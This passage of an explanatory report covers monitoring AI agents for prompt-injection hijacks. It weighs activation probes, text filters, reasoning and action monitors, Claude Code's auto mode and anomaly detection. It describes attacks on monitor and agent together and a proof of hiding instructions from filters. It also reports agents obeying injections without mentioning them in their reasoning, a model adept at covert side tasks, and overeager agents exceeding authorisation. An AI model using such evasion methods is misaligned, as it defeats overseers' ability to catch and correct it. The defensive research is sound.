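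Wang and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at both the monitor and the agent. On the code-completion task, these succeeded in up to 9% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for ordinary attacks. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attackers had overcome many published detectors, and Wang and colleagues do not claim theirs is an exception.

### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, usually thousands of them. These are the token's activations. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

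*z* = **w** · **h** + *b*, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant. Suppose **h** had only two entries, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and *b* were −1. Then *z* would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and *p* would be about 0.73.

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many texts, some containing planted instructions, and save the activations from one layer. They usually use the activations at the last token before the model replies, because these can reflect all the earlier text. An algorithm then adjusts **w** and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model doesn't change, and running the probe takes almost no extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

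One difficulty is that activations also reflect the user's request and the subject of the document. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, dealt with this by subtraction. They recorded the activations once after the model had processed only the user's task and again after it had also processed the outside text, and gave the probe the difference:

Δ = **h**(task and text) − **h**(task)

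For the payments assistant, activations would be recorded once after the clerk's request and again after the invoice. A planted instruction should shift them differently from an ordinary list of timber and prices. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on harmless extra instructions, such as trivia questions, and tested it on malicious ones. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, its AUC was at least 0.99 at the best layer.

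Those figures are out of date, because they come from 2023 and 2024 models that were mostly answering questions about a paragraph and had no tools to misuse. Even then, the probe did only slightly better than classifiers that read the text. On one model, the probe had an AUC of 0.996, while two text classifiers had 0.988 and 0.974. On a harder collection, with longer documents, more languages and computer code, the probe's AUC fell to 0.934, below the 0.959 of a commercial classifier whose training data resembled the test. After retraining on similar data, the probe reached 0.989, so its accuracy depended on its training data, much as a text classifier's does.

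### Exposure signals in current agents

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (August 2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues tested probes on agents that take many steps, using eight open models from Qwen3.5-2B (2 billion parameters) to Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion). They combined AgentDojo's four groups of tasks with four sets of standing instructions and six attack templates, which gave 92 valid settings, and collected about 61,000 runs for most of the models.

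The researchers trained probes to detect whether a step is exposed, meaning that the latest tool result contains a planted instruction, whether or not the agent obeys it. They trained each probe on eight settings and tested it on 16 others with new tasks, new standing instructions and a new attack template. The AUC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the eight models and was 0.977 for Kimi-K3, so the signal does not disappear in very large models. Probes with random weights scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on average.

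The probes also worked beyond their training data. One trained on Qwen3-8B reached an AUC of 0.965 on two outside benchmarks, and training in English carried over to a Chinese version of AgentDojo with an AUC of 0.940. When Qwen3-8B processed the text of other models' recorded runs, its probe worked about as well as those models' own probes. A company that rents a closed model and can't access its activations might therefore run a small open model alongside it as a detector.

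There are two reasons to discount the main result a little. Two of the four attack templates in the test share most of their wording with a template used in training, so they are only partly unseen. The layer reported for each model is also the one that scored best on the test set, which favours the probe. The results on outside benchmarks partly ease both concerns.

The probes also remained effective when a language model kept rewriting the injections until they hijacked the agent, with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on two models. But this attacker had no incentive to fool the probes, and Dong and colleagues say their tests do not establish robustness against an attacker who optimises against the probes directly.

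### Present, noticed or obeyed

An alarm on the invoice could mean that the invoice contains a planted instruction, that the assistant has noticed the instruction, or that the assistant is going to obey it. These don't always occur together, and a monitor that is excellent at detecting one may be poor at detecting another.

Dong and colleagues trained their probes to detect whether an instruction is present, which depends only on the text and may reveal little about whether the agent will obey. GLM-5.2, one of the largest models in the study, encountered a planted instruction in 39,800 runs, and attackers achieved their goal in 0.4% of them. Even with a perfect detector of planted instructions, only about one in 250 alarms on that model would precede a successful hijack. For Qwen3-8B, the figure would be about one in four.

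Noticing is harder to define, because it concerns how the model treats the text. Abdelnabi and colleagues had one model summarise conversations that naturally contained instructions. The signal weakened as they worded the prompt more firmly to make the model ignore those instructions, until it matched the level for clean text. This suggests the signal depends partly on whether the model treats a sentence as an order. Yet in a separate test, the signal was about as strong when the model carried out the planted instruction as when it didn't.

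Dong and colleagues tested 128 candidate descriptions of what their probes were detecting. They asked each model, at the start of its reasoning, whether a description applied, and compared the answers with the probe's scores. The description that a risk of prompt injection was present was not the best match for any of the eight models. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. If the probe is detecting directives, legitimate invoices that contain directives could also trigger it. However, the match is only a correlation, and the wording of the questions may affect it.

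An agent can also notice an attack and obey it anyway. Dong and colleagues found two common failures at exposed steps that the probe had flagged. The agent either never mentioned the danger in its reasoning, or recognised it and still did what the attacker wanted. They call this a knowledge–action gap.

Jia and colleagues tested directly whether monitors can predict early on if an agent will obey an injection. Every case in their experiment contained an injection, so a monitor that detected only its presence would have an AUC of 0.5. Probes and simple word-based classifiers, applied when the agent read the injection, had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.80. A monitor given the agent's exact probability of obeying in each situation would have scored 0.83 to 0.99. The monitors therefore missed some of what was predictable, but the outcome was also not fully determined when the agent read the injection. Probes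 did no better than word-based classifiers at that point or during the first fifth of the agent's reasoning, so monitoring the activations gave no earlier warning than monitoring the text.

Whether it is enough to detect the presence of injected instructions depends on what the alarm triggers. If the alarm sends an invoice to a clerk, detecting their presence is enough, because no honest supplier needs to give orders to the assistant. But an assistant that sorts suspected phishing e-mails for a security team will encounter such instructions all day, so the team would learn nothing new from an alarm that only detects their presence.

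An exposure alarm can also trigger a mild response. Dong and colleagues used theirs to insert a short warning into the agent's reasoning and keep it active for the next three turns. In eight difficult settings, this cut the share of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. The agent completed 69.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 54.3% when the warning was always on, so the probe mainly helped by reducing disruption to harmless work. Because the response is so mild, it matters much less that most exposed agents would have resisted the attack anyway.

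### What Anthropic's deployed probes add

Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products. The probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that looks like a planted instruction. Anthropic doesn't specify in its description whether the probes read activations or only text. The table shows their effect in the coding tests, where models with reasoning on faced the stronger version of Shade at 200 attempts per scenario.

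| Model | Attempts, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

On Fable 5.1, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded, but they prevented every breach in only two of the scenarios that were otherwise breached. Both figures are needed because they apply to different attackers. Someone who sends one such attack to each of a thousand companies would hijack about 128 agents instead of 569, while someone who can keep attacking one company without consequences would almost always get in eventually. The scenarios that were still breached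 had an average of roughly 28 successful attempts each, so these breaches were not flukes.

The test leaves out how a company might respond to an alarm. Suppose the difference between 56.87% and 12.80% came entirely from attempts the probes blocked, and the company shut the attacker out at the first alarm. If all scenarios were alike, the attacker would get in before the first alarm about 23% of the time (12.80 divided by 56.87). The figure would be lower if the probes also flagged attempts that were going to fail. A probe that barely changes the number of breached scenarios in a test could still prevent most break-ins if somebody responds to its alarms.

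The probes helped Sonnet 5 much less than the other models. If they had missed the same fraction of successful attacks as on Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5's attack success rate would have fallen to about 4% instead of 15.76%. A likely explanation is that the attacks that succeed against Sonnet 5 are also the hardest for the probes to detect. Whatever the cause, multiplying a model's attack success rate by a detector's miss rate can badly underestimate the combined risk.

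The older version of Shade was easier to stop. Probes cut its success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% of attempts to 2.05%, and the number of breached scenarios from 31 to 18. The probes made no difference in the graphical-interface tests, where attacks on Fable 5.1 almost never succeeded even without them. Anthropic doesn't publish a false positive rate with these results, so they don't show how often the probes would interrupt legitimate work.

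### A proof that some inputs will get past any fast filter

Better training data might improve all these detectors, but filtering has a theoretical limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They write about users who want harmful answers, but the argument also applies to planted text, since user prompts and planted text both reach the model as input.

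The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. A standard one starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. With *n* = 5 × 11 = 55, a starting number of 2 and ten squarings, the answer is 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but someone who knows the primes can calculate (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, divide 1,024 by 40, and use the remainder, 24, as the exponent instead, which gives the same answer. This shortcut saves little with numbers this small, but with enormous primes and billions of squarings it takes moments. Anyone who doesn't know the primes must do the squarings one after another, so adding processors doesn't help.

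The attacker makes a puzzle that the target model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, and encrypts a harmful instruction with the answer as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random digits to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. The attacker then generates an innocent-looking prompt with a program that normally chooses its words at random, but uses these digits in place of the random choices. The filter can't tell the result from the program's ordinary output. The target model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

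This requires several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter must be much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a company with an equally powerful filter it trusted could use that in place of the model.
- Innocent prompts must be varied enough to have room for the hidden digits.
- The model must be one that decodes and obeys such messages. The theorem establishes that such a model can exist, and the proof constructs one for the purpose.

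The last assumption is the least realistic. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but point out that apparently artificial weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. They also prove stronger results for cases where the model and the attacker cooperate, using either a shared secret key or a key that the model publishes. In those cases, even a filter that runs for longer than the model fails if it can't break the encryption. A backdoor in the training data could in principle create such a model, though nobody has shown that any current agent behaves like this.

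The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible model, but it doesn't determine how many real attacks a filter will catch. AgentWatcher's results on AgentDojo are still evidence of how well it detects the attacks it was tested on. The proof also assumes that the filter can't access the model's internals, so it doesn't cover a probe that reads activations after the model has done the decoding, though such a probe may not work either.

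A company can also avoid the assumption about varied inputs. If ordinary software extracts the amount, the date and the invoice number from each invoice and discards everything else, very little room remains for a hidden message. Another theorem by Ball and colleagues deals with filters that rewrite text, but it covers only edits mild enough for a hidden watermark to survive, and extracting three fields would delete nearly all the text. With only those fields, the assistant could no longer answer a question about the delivery terms.

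Their result for filters on a model's output holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it applies where the harm is hard to recognise from the output, as in a long business plan with a harmful consequence buried in it. A request to replace a supplier's bank account is much easier to judge, because the company can check it against its own records, however well the fraudster disguised the instruction that led to it.

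## Can a hijack be detected from what the agent writes and does?

A filter on the fraudster's invoice can check only the document. After the payments assistant reads the invoice, it produces evidence about this particular run, first in its chain of thought and then in the tool calls it requests. A monitor that uses this evidence gives less warning but can predict the outcome better.

### Three monitors on one invoice

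A reasoning monitor is usually a second language model that reads the assistant's chain of thought as it appears. In the running example, it might flag a passage where the assistant treats the change of account as part of the clerk's request. The monitor needs the reasoning text, which is not available from some commercial models. Jia and colleagues, for example, could not get it from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each check takes one call to the monitoring model, which can raise an alarm before the assistant has requested anything.

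An action check compares a tool call the assistant requests with what the clerk asked for. Here, the clerk asked for a payment of £8,200, but the assistant has requested an edit to a supplier record. The check can work with just the clerk's request and the proposed call, and it uses one model call per action checked. It can detect the hijack only after the assistant has followed the fraudster's instruction. The harness can still refuse the edit, but any earlier call that the check wrongly allowed has already taken effect.

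The third monitor simulates what the assistant might do next. It pauses the assistant partway through its reasoning, lets it continue several times from there, and gives a judge the tool calls from each continuation. If most continuations change the merchant's account, the monitor raises an alarm. It can warn as early as a reasoning monitor, but it uses far more compute. In the banking runs that Jia and colleagues monitored, the median length of the reasoning was 1,432 tokens. One check 30% of the way through reasoning of that length, with four continuations, would add about 4,000 tokens and four calls to the judge.

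Simulation also requires software that can restart the model from partial reasoning. If a hijack only becomes visible after several steps, the continuations must also carry out tool calls, so they need a sandbox, an isolated copy of the company's systems where no real money moves.

### Ranking risky situations

Suppose the company runs the assistant on the fraudster's invoice four times. The assistant changes the merchant's account in two runs and resists in the other two. A reasoning monitor scores the hijacked runs 80 and 40 out of 100, and the other two 60 and 20. Of the four possible pairs of a hijacked run and a resisting one, the monitor scores the hijacked run higher in three, so its within-situation AUC is 0.75. A filter that reads only the invoice gives all four runs the same score. Every pair is a tie, which counts as half, so the filter's within-situation AUC is always 0.5.

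The ordinary AUC also compares runs from different situations, so a monitor can do well on it without distinguishing hijacked runs from other runs in the same situation. Suppose one invoice hijacks the assistant in three of four runs and another does so in one of four. A monitor scores every run of the first invoice 80 and every run of the second 20. There are 16 pairs of one hijacked run and one that wasn't hijacked. The monitor ranks nine correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on the other six. Its AUC is 0.75, although its scores depend only on which invoice the assistant read. With 50 invoices of each kind, the AUC would still be 0.75, and fewer than 1% of the pairs would compare two runs of the same invoice.

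Jia and colleagues found this pattern in real monitors. When GPT-4o read the first 30% of the reasoning on banking tasks, its ordinary AUC was 0.58. Replacing each run's score with the average score for its situation raised the AUC to 0.64, and the within-situation AUC was about 0.5, so the differences in its scores between runs of the same situation only added noise. DeepSeek-v4-flash, with its own reasoning switched on, had an ordinary AUC of 0.76, which fell to 0.64 after the same averaging. Its within-situation AUC was 0.74, so it was mostly predicting individual runs.

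A monitor that only ranks situations can still be useful, such as for deciding which invoices a clerk should handle. But if the company uses it to interrupt the assistant, it will stop many runs in which the assistant would have resisted and miss others that end in a hijack. A developer who reports that a monitor detects hijacks early should also report the within-situation AUC, which requires running each situation more than once.

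### The ceiling set by partial reasoning

Partway through the agent's reasoning, the outcome is still partly undecided, so no monitor can predict it perfectly. The decision ceiling is the within-situation AUC of an ideal monitor, one that scores each partial run by its exact probability of ending in a hijack.

An ideal monitor ranks the runs by that probability. Suppose two partial runs of the same situation have probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. A monitor that ranks the first run higher is right when only the first ends in a hijack, which has probability *q*₁(1 − *q*₂). It is wrong when only the second does, which has probability *q*₂(1 − *q*₁). The first probability minus the second is *q*₁ − *q*₂, so the monitor is more likely to be right than wrong when it ranks the run with the higher probability first.

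Jia and colleagues estimate these probabilities by resampling, the method they also used to study how the decision forms during reasoning. In the four-run example, they would cut each chain of thought at the halfway point and let it continue four times. Suppose the continuations of the two hijacked runs include four and two hijacks, and those of the two runs that resisted include two and none. Ranking the runs by these counts gets three pairs right and ties on the fourth, so the ceiling is 0.875. A monitor that scores 0.75 could therefore have predicted the outcomes better from the same text, while one that scores 0.87 has almost no room to improve, even though it still makes mistakes.

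Four continuations give only a rough estimate of each probability, and the noise tends to make the measured ceiling too low, so a good monitor can sometimes score slightly above it.

### How close the monitors came

The monitored agents were Qwen3-8B, on banking and Slack tasks, and Qwen3-14B, on banking tasks. The researchers cut the reasoning at 30%, 50% and 70% of its length. They identified the planted instruction for the reasoning monitors, which wouldn't happen in real use, but did not give them the user's request. The judges of simulated calls were given the user's request and the tool result containing the injection, but had to identify any planted instruction themselves. The table gives within-situation AUCs for Qwen3-8B on banking tasks.

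| Monitor | 30% of reasoning | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision ceiling | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, reading the reasoning | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek without reasoning, reading the reasoning | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5, reading the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek with reasoning, reading the reasoning | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
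| GPT-5, judging simulated calls | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The two weaker reasoning monitors, GPT-4o and DeepSeek without reasoning, fell significantly short of the ceiling in all 15 comparisons across the three settings. Jia and colleagues predicted before the experiment that these monitors would reach 0.70 by 30% of the reasoning, but neither did. The three stronger monitors fell significantly short in three of 18 comparisons. They didn't necessarily reach the ceiling in the other 15, because with only 32 to 39 situations per setting, GPT-5's shortfall of 0.11 at 30% was not statistically significant.

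The weaker monitors missed hijacks mostly because they misread the text. In 33 of the banking runs that ended in a hijack, the outcome was already settled halfway through the agent's reasoning, meaning that all four continuations from that point also ended in a hijack. Both weaker monitors scored nine of these partial texts below 30 out of 100, although the agent discussed the injection in seven of them. In one run, the agent considered whether the attacker's account number belonged to a different account or was a typing error. Both weaker monitors gave this text the lowest score, while all three stronger ones flagged it. The monitor's instructions also mattered. When DeepSeek, run without reasoning, was asked to predict the agent's next tool call first, its average shortfall on banking tasks fell by more than half.

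Simulated calls gave the best early predictions. With GPT-5 as the judge, the monitor came within 0.01 to 0.04 of the ceiling, and the gap was never significant. The judge's ability still mattered, because the monitor fell 0.17 to 0.38 short with GPT-4o. GPT-4o often couldn't tell planted actions from requested ones, even when it saw the agent's actual calls. When the researchers told it what the planted instruction was, the gap shrank to 0.06 or less.

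The researchers estimated the ceiling from the same four continuations that GPT-5 judged, so GPT-5's score and the ceiling differ mainly in whether GPT-5 or a program with the answer key decided which continuations were hijacks. This makes the near-match between them less impressive, though it does show that GPT-5 is good at recognising planted actions. How well simulation predicts a run depends mostly on how many continuations a company can generate. With only one, the AUC at 30% of the reasoning was 0.70 to 0.77.

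There is still good evidence that actions are easier to judge than reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.09 below the ceiling when it read the reasoning and 0.02 below when it judged simulated calls from the same runs.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00 when they judged the calls that the agent had actually requested. These checks had no lead time because they ran after the agent had made its requests.

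All these AUCs come from runs where the agent had read an injection, so they don't measure how often the monitors would interrupt harmless work. Jia and colleagues examined some false alarms from simulation on Slack tasks. In some continuations, the agent read every channel because the user's task required it, but this was also the first step of the attacker's goal. In others, it forwarded an article that still contained the planted text. Neither counted as a hijack, although a company might want to know about the second.

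The monitors also give less warning than the percentages suggest, because a deployed monitor can't determine when the agent has finished 30% of its reasoning. On Slack, the stronger monitors reached 0.77 to 0.78 after 256 tokens. On banking, no reasoning monitor scored above 0.62 at 512 tokens, and the stronger ones needed 1,024 to reach 0.81 or 0.82. By then, a typical banking run was more than two-thirds of the way through its reasoning.

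The agents in this experiment had 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and the stronger monitors were far more capable than the agents. A company whose assistant already runs on one of the best available models can't get a monitor with a similar advantage over it.

### What the reasoning can leave out

The main argument for monitoring an agent's reasoning is that the reasoning helps determine its actions. The resampling experiments showed that holding part of a chain of thought fixed changes what the agent does next, so the text does more than describe a choice already made. Reasoning can also reveal a bad intention behind a call that looks harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason to use reasoning monitors alongside a check on actions, though neither safeguard in the product it describes reads the agent's reasoning.

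The main objection is that an agent's written reasoning may omit what drives its actions. For this reason, Jia and colleagues describe reasoning monitors as promising but fragile, citing 2025 papers by Baker, Korbak and Chen and their respective colleagues. In one of their own runs, the injection asked the agent to change the password on the user's bank account. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had searched for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. It had mentioned neither a password nor the planted text. It then changed the password, and so did all four continuations from the same point. Every reasoning monitor scored this text close to zero, while the judges shown the simulated calls rated a hijack as nearly certain.

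This run is evidence for both sides. The agent resisted in other runs from the same situation, so the partial reasoning probably helped determine the outcome, yet it contained nothing a reader could recognise as a hijack. A better monitor would not solve this problem, because text can influence an action without revealing it.

In the hardest cases, the agent fairly often didn't mention the injection in its reasoning. Given the first 30% of the reasoning, the stronger monitors gave low scores to six banking runs and nine Slack runs in which that text showed the agent had already settled on a hijack. In three of those banking runs and six of the Slack runs, the agent had not mentioned the injection by that point. These counts are small and come from one small model, and the agent may have mentioned the injection later in some of those runs.

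An agent's activations can reveal an injection that its reasoning doesn't mention. Dong and colleagues found strong signals of planted instructions even in the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Probes on these base models had AUCs of 0.964 and 0.945. Yet the finished assistants often failed to mention the danger in their reasoning. A probe on incoming data could therefore catch some attacks that a reasoning monitor would miss.

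More capable models may also be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was among the best it had tested at controlling the content of its own reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The evidence applies most directly to a model that conceals its own aims, whereas the silent runs of Qwen3-8B look more like confusion than concealment.

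The objection is strong enough that a company shouldn't let the assistant act just because its reasoning looks innocent. An alarm from a strong reasoning monitor is useful early evidence of a hijack, but the company should still check the assistant's request to edit a supplier record separately, even if the text before it looks innocent.

### Auto mode: checking what comes in and what goes out

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has such a check. It used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, software makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August.

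Auto mode has two layers. Anthropic's prompt injection probes screen tool results and, when they flag one, add a warning to the agent's context. A separate classifier, itself a language model, checks actions before the harness carries them out. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the user's project, skip the classifier.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning and replies because a persuasive but mistaken justification could sway the decision, and removes tool results because planted text arrives through them. In the running example, the classifier would receive the clerk's request for a payment and the assistant's attempt to change a supplier's account. Even without the invoice, it could detect that nobody at the company had requested the change.

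Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. When it received the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it missed more actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had clearly asked for.

To limit compute, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. The second reasons only about the actions that the first flags. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second cleared most of them, which left a false positive rate of 0.4%. An agent that makes 200 checked calls in a long session would still have about an even chance of at least one false alarm.

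The second stage also clears some actions that it should block. Together, the two stages missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The agents in these 52 cases were overeager and had not been hijacked, so the miss rate for planted instructions may be different. A hijacked agent will often do something the user never mentioned, which should be easier to catch than an agent taking the user's request too far.

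An alternative is to ask a person to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests rejected only about 5%. The study probably somewhat understates how careful people are, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but a clerk who approves dozens of routine changes a day may not be much more careful than they were.

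### How auto mode performed under attack

In Anthropic's browser tests of September 2026, 2.64% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded without added safeguards, spread over ten of the 110 scenarios. With auto mode on and ten attempts per scenario, none succeeded. The result for the previous model, Fable 5, is stronger evidence that auto mode works, because more attacks succeeded without it. Auto mode reduced the share of successful attempts on that model from 6.04% to 0.09%, which was a single attack.

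These figures don't show which layer stopped the attacks, because Anthropic reports browser results only with both layers on or both off. More importantly, testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them in response to auto mode. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently, but attacks that get past the first layer may also be more likely than most to get past the second. The stronger version of Shade, which breached most coding scenarios even with probes on, would be a better test of the action classifier, but Anthropic's published coding results do not include such a test.

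Anthropic also commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which made ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts on these models succeeded without safeguards, or about two in total, so the result shows little about how much auto mode helps. The test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where turning on Codex's own automated review of actions cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Here too, the attacks had been developed against Opus 4.7.

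Attackers who study a defence find ways past it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% in a test that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. In late August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got an attack past auto mode. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to important systems.

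An action check also depends on how specific the user's request is. A change to the supplier record stands out if the clerk only asked the assistant to pay the invoice, but it matches the request if the clerk asked it to update the merchant's details before paying. Anthropic's classifier couldn't tell where the new account number came from, because it never receives tool results. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against planted text. Giving the classifier the invoice wouldn't expose the fraud either, because the fraudster's account number would match the one on the invoice. The clerk's company would have to check the number against information from outside the session, such as the merchant's payment history.

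## What can anomaly detection across many sessions add?

A check on a single action examines only one request, such as a change to one supplier's bank account. Comparing a month of sessions might reveal that eleven suppliers have been switched to the same account. Anomaly detection software automates this kind of comparison. It builds a baseline of an agent's normal behaviour and flags sessions that depart from it.

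The method is much older than AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) quotes an early report by James Anderson on signs that an intruder is using somebody else's computer account, such as activity at odd hours and unusual volumes of data or patterns of file access. For the payments assistant, a baseline might cover which tools it calls and in what order, whom it pays, and how much.

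*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes two simple measures. One is novelty, such as a merchant receiving money in an account it has never used. The other is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. If the assistant edits an average of four supplier records a week, with a standard deviation of two, a week with ten edits has a z-score of 3.

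A baseline needs only a record of ordinary work, not the examples or descriptions of attacks that a filter for known attacks requires. It can therefore catch a compromised tool or a false memory that nobody thought to look for, if the tool or memory makes the agent do something unusual. But unusual behaviour is often innocent. For example, an honest merchant may start receiving money in a new account because it has changed banks.

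### Why normal behaviour is hard to define

An agent can usually do the same job correctly in many ways, and a more capable agent can find more of them. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by giving each task a set of faithful action sequences. Drift begins at the first step where the run no longer fits any of them. That set can be very large. If the agent must look up five unrelated facts before paying an invoice, it can do so in 5! = 120 different orders. A baseline that has recorded 30 of those orders would treat the other 90 as new.

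*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* argues the opposite, that agents are more predictable than people because companies build each one for a limited purpose. This is plausible for an assistant that only pays invoices, but less so for a general coding agent.

Normal behaviour also changes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its guidance that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends updating the baseline weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable agents. But if nobody notices a slow series of hijacks, each update will make them part of the baseline.

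New tools also cause false alarms. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial agent sessions. One detector combined counts of each tool's use with general features such as session length. It flagged 19% of harmless sessions when every tool was familiar, and 66% when the tools' names were hidden so that none was familiar. For a detector that read the tool calls in order, the rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some names at random during training largely solved this problem for the second detector.

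Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52. Detectors with the same designs reached 0.74 to nearly 1 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. Some of the highest scores reflected quirks of the data, because five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. All these detectors learned from labelled hijacks, which a company building a baseline from its own records would seldom have.

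### One million sessions and 100 hijacks

Suppose the assistant, used by many companies, runs 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are hijacked. A detector catches 99% of hijacks and falsely flags 1% of harmless sessions, so it raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one in 100 of these 10,098 alarms is real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

If *π* is the share of sessions that are hijacked, *T* the share of hijacks the detector catches and *F* its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

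*πT* / [*πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*]

When *π* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *F*. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would find one more hijack among the million sessions, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms.

Axelsson made this argument for computer networks in 1999, using the example of a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected security staff to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false, and doubted that detectors could reach such a low false alarm rate while still catching most intrusions.

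Detectors of hijacked agents can be far worse than the one in the example. On AgentDrift, the combined detector had a respectable AUC of 0.88. At the threshold Abbasi and colleagues chose from the training data, it caught 77% of hijacks but also flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise twelve false alarms for every real one. In the million sessions above, it would raise about 192,000 alarms, of which 77 would be real.

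The result also depends on the kind of harmless sessions. At the same 2%, 11.7% of alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they all came from the collection's deliberately difficult cases. Published tests tend not to show these problems. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none varied that share.

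### Adding a second check

The company could send the 10,098 flagged sessions to a second detector with the same accuracy and investigate only those it also flags. If the detectors make independent errors, the second one flags 98 of the 99 real alarms but only 100 of the 9,999 false ones. About half of the remaining alarms are real.

Errors are seldom independent, because a session that looks odd to one detector often looks odd to another. If each detector has a false positive rate *f*, and their false alarms have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both flag a harmless session is

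*f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*)

The table applies this to the million sessions, still assuming that the two detectors miss different hijacks.

| Correlation of false alarms | False alarms from both | Real alarms from both | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98 | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 98 | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 5,049 | 98 | 1.9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 produces eleven times as many false alarms as independence.

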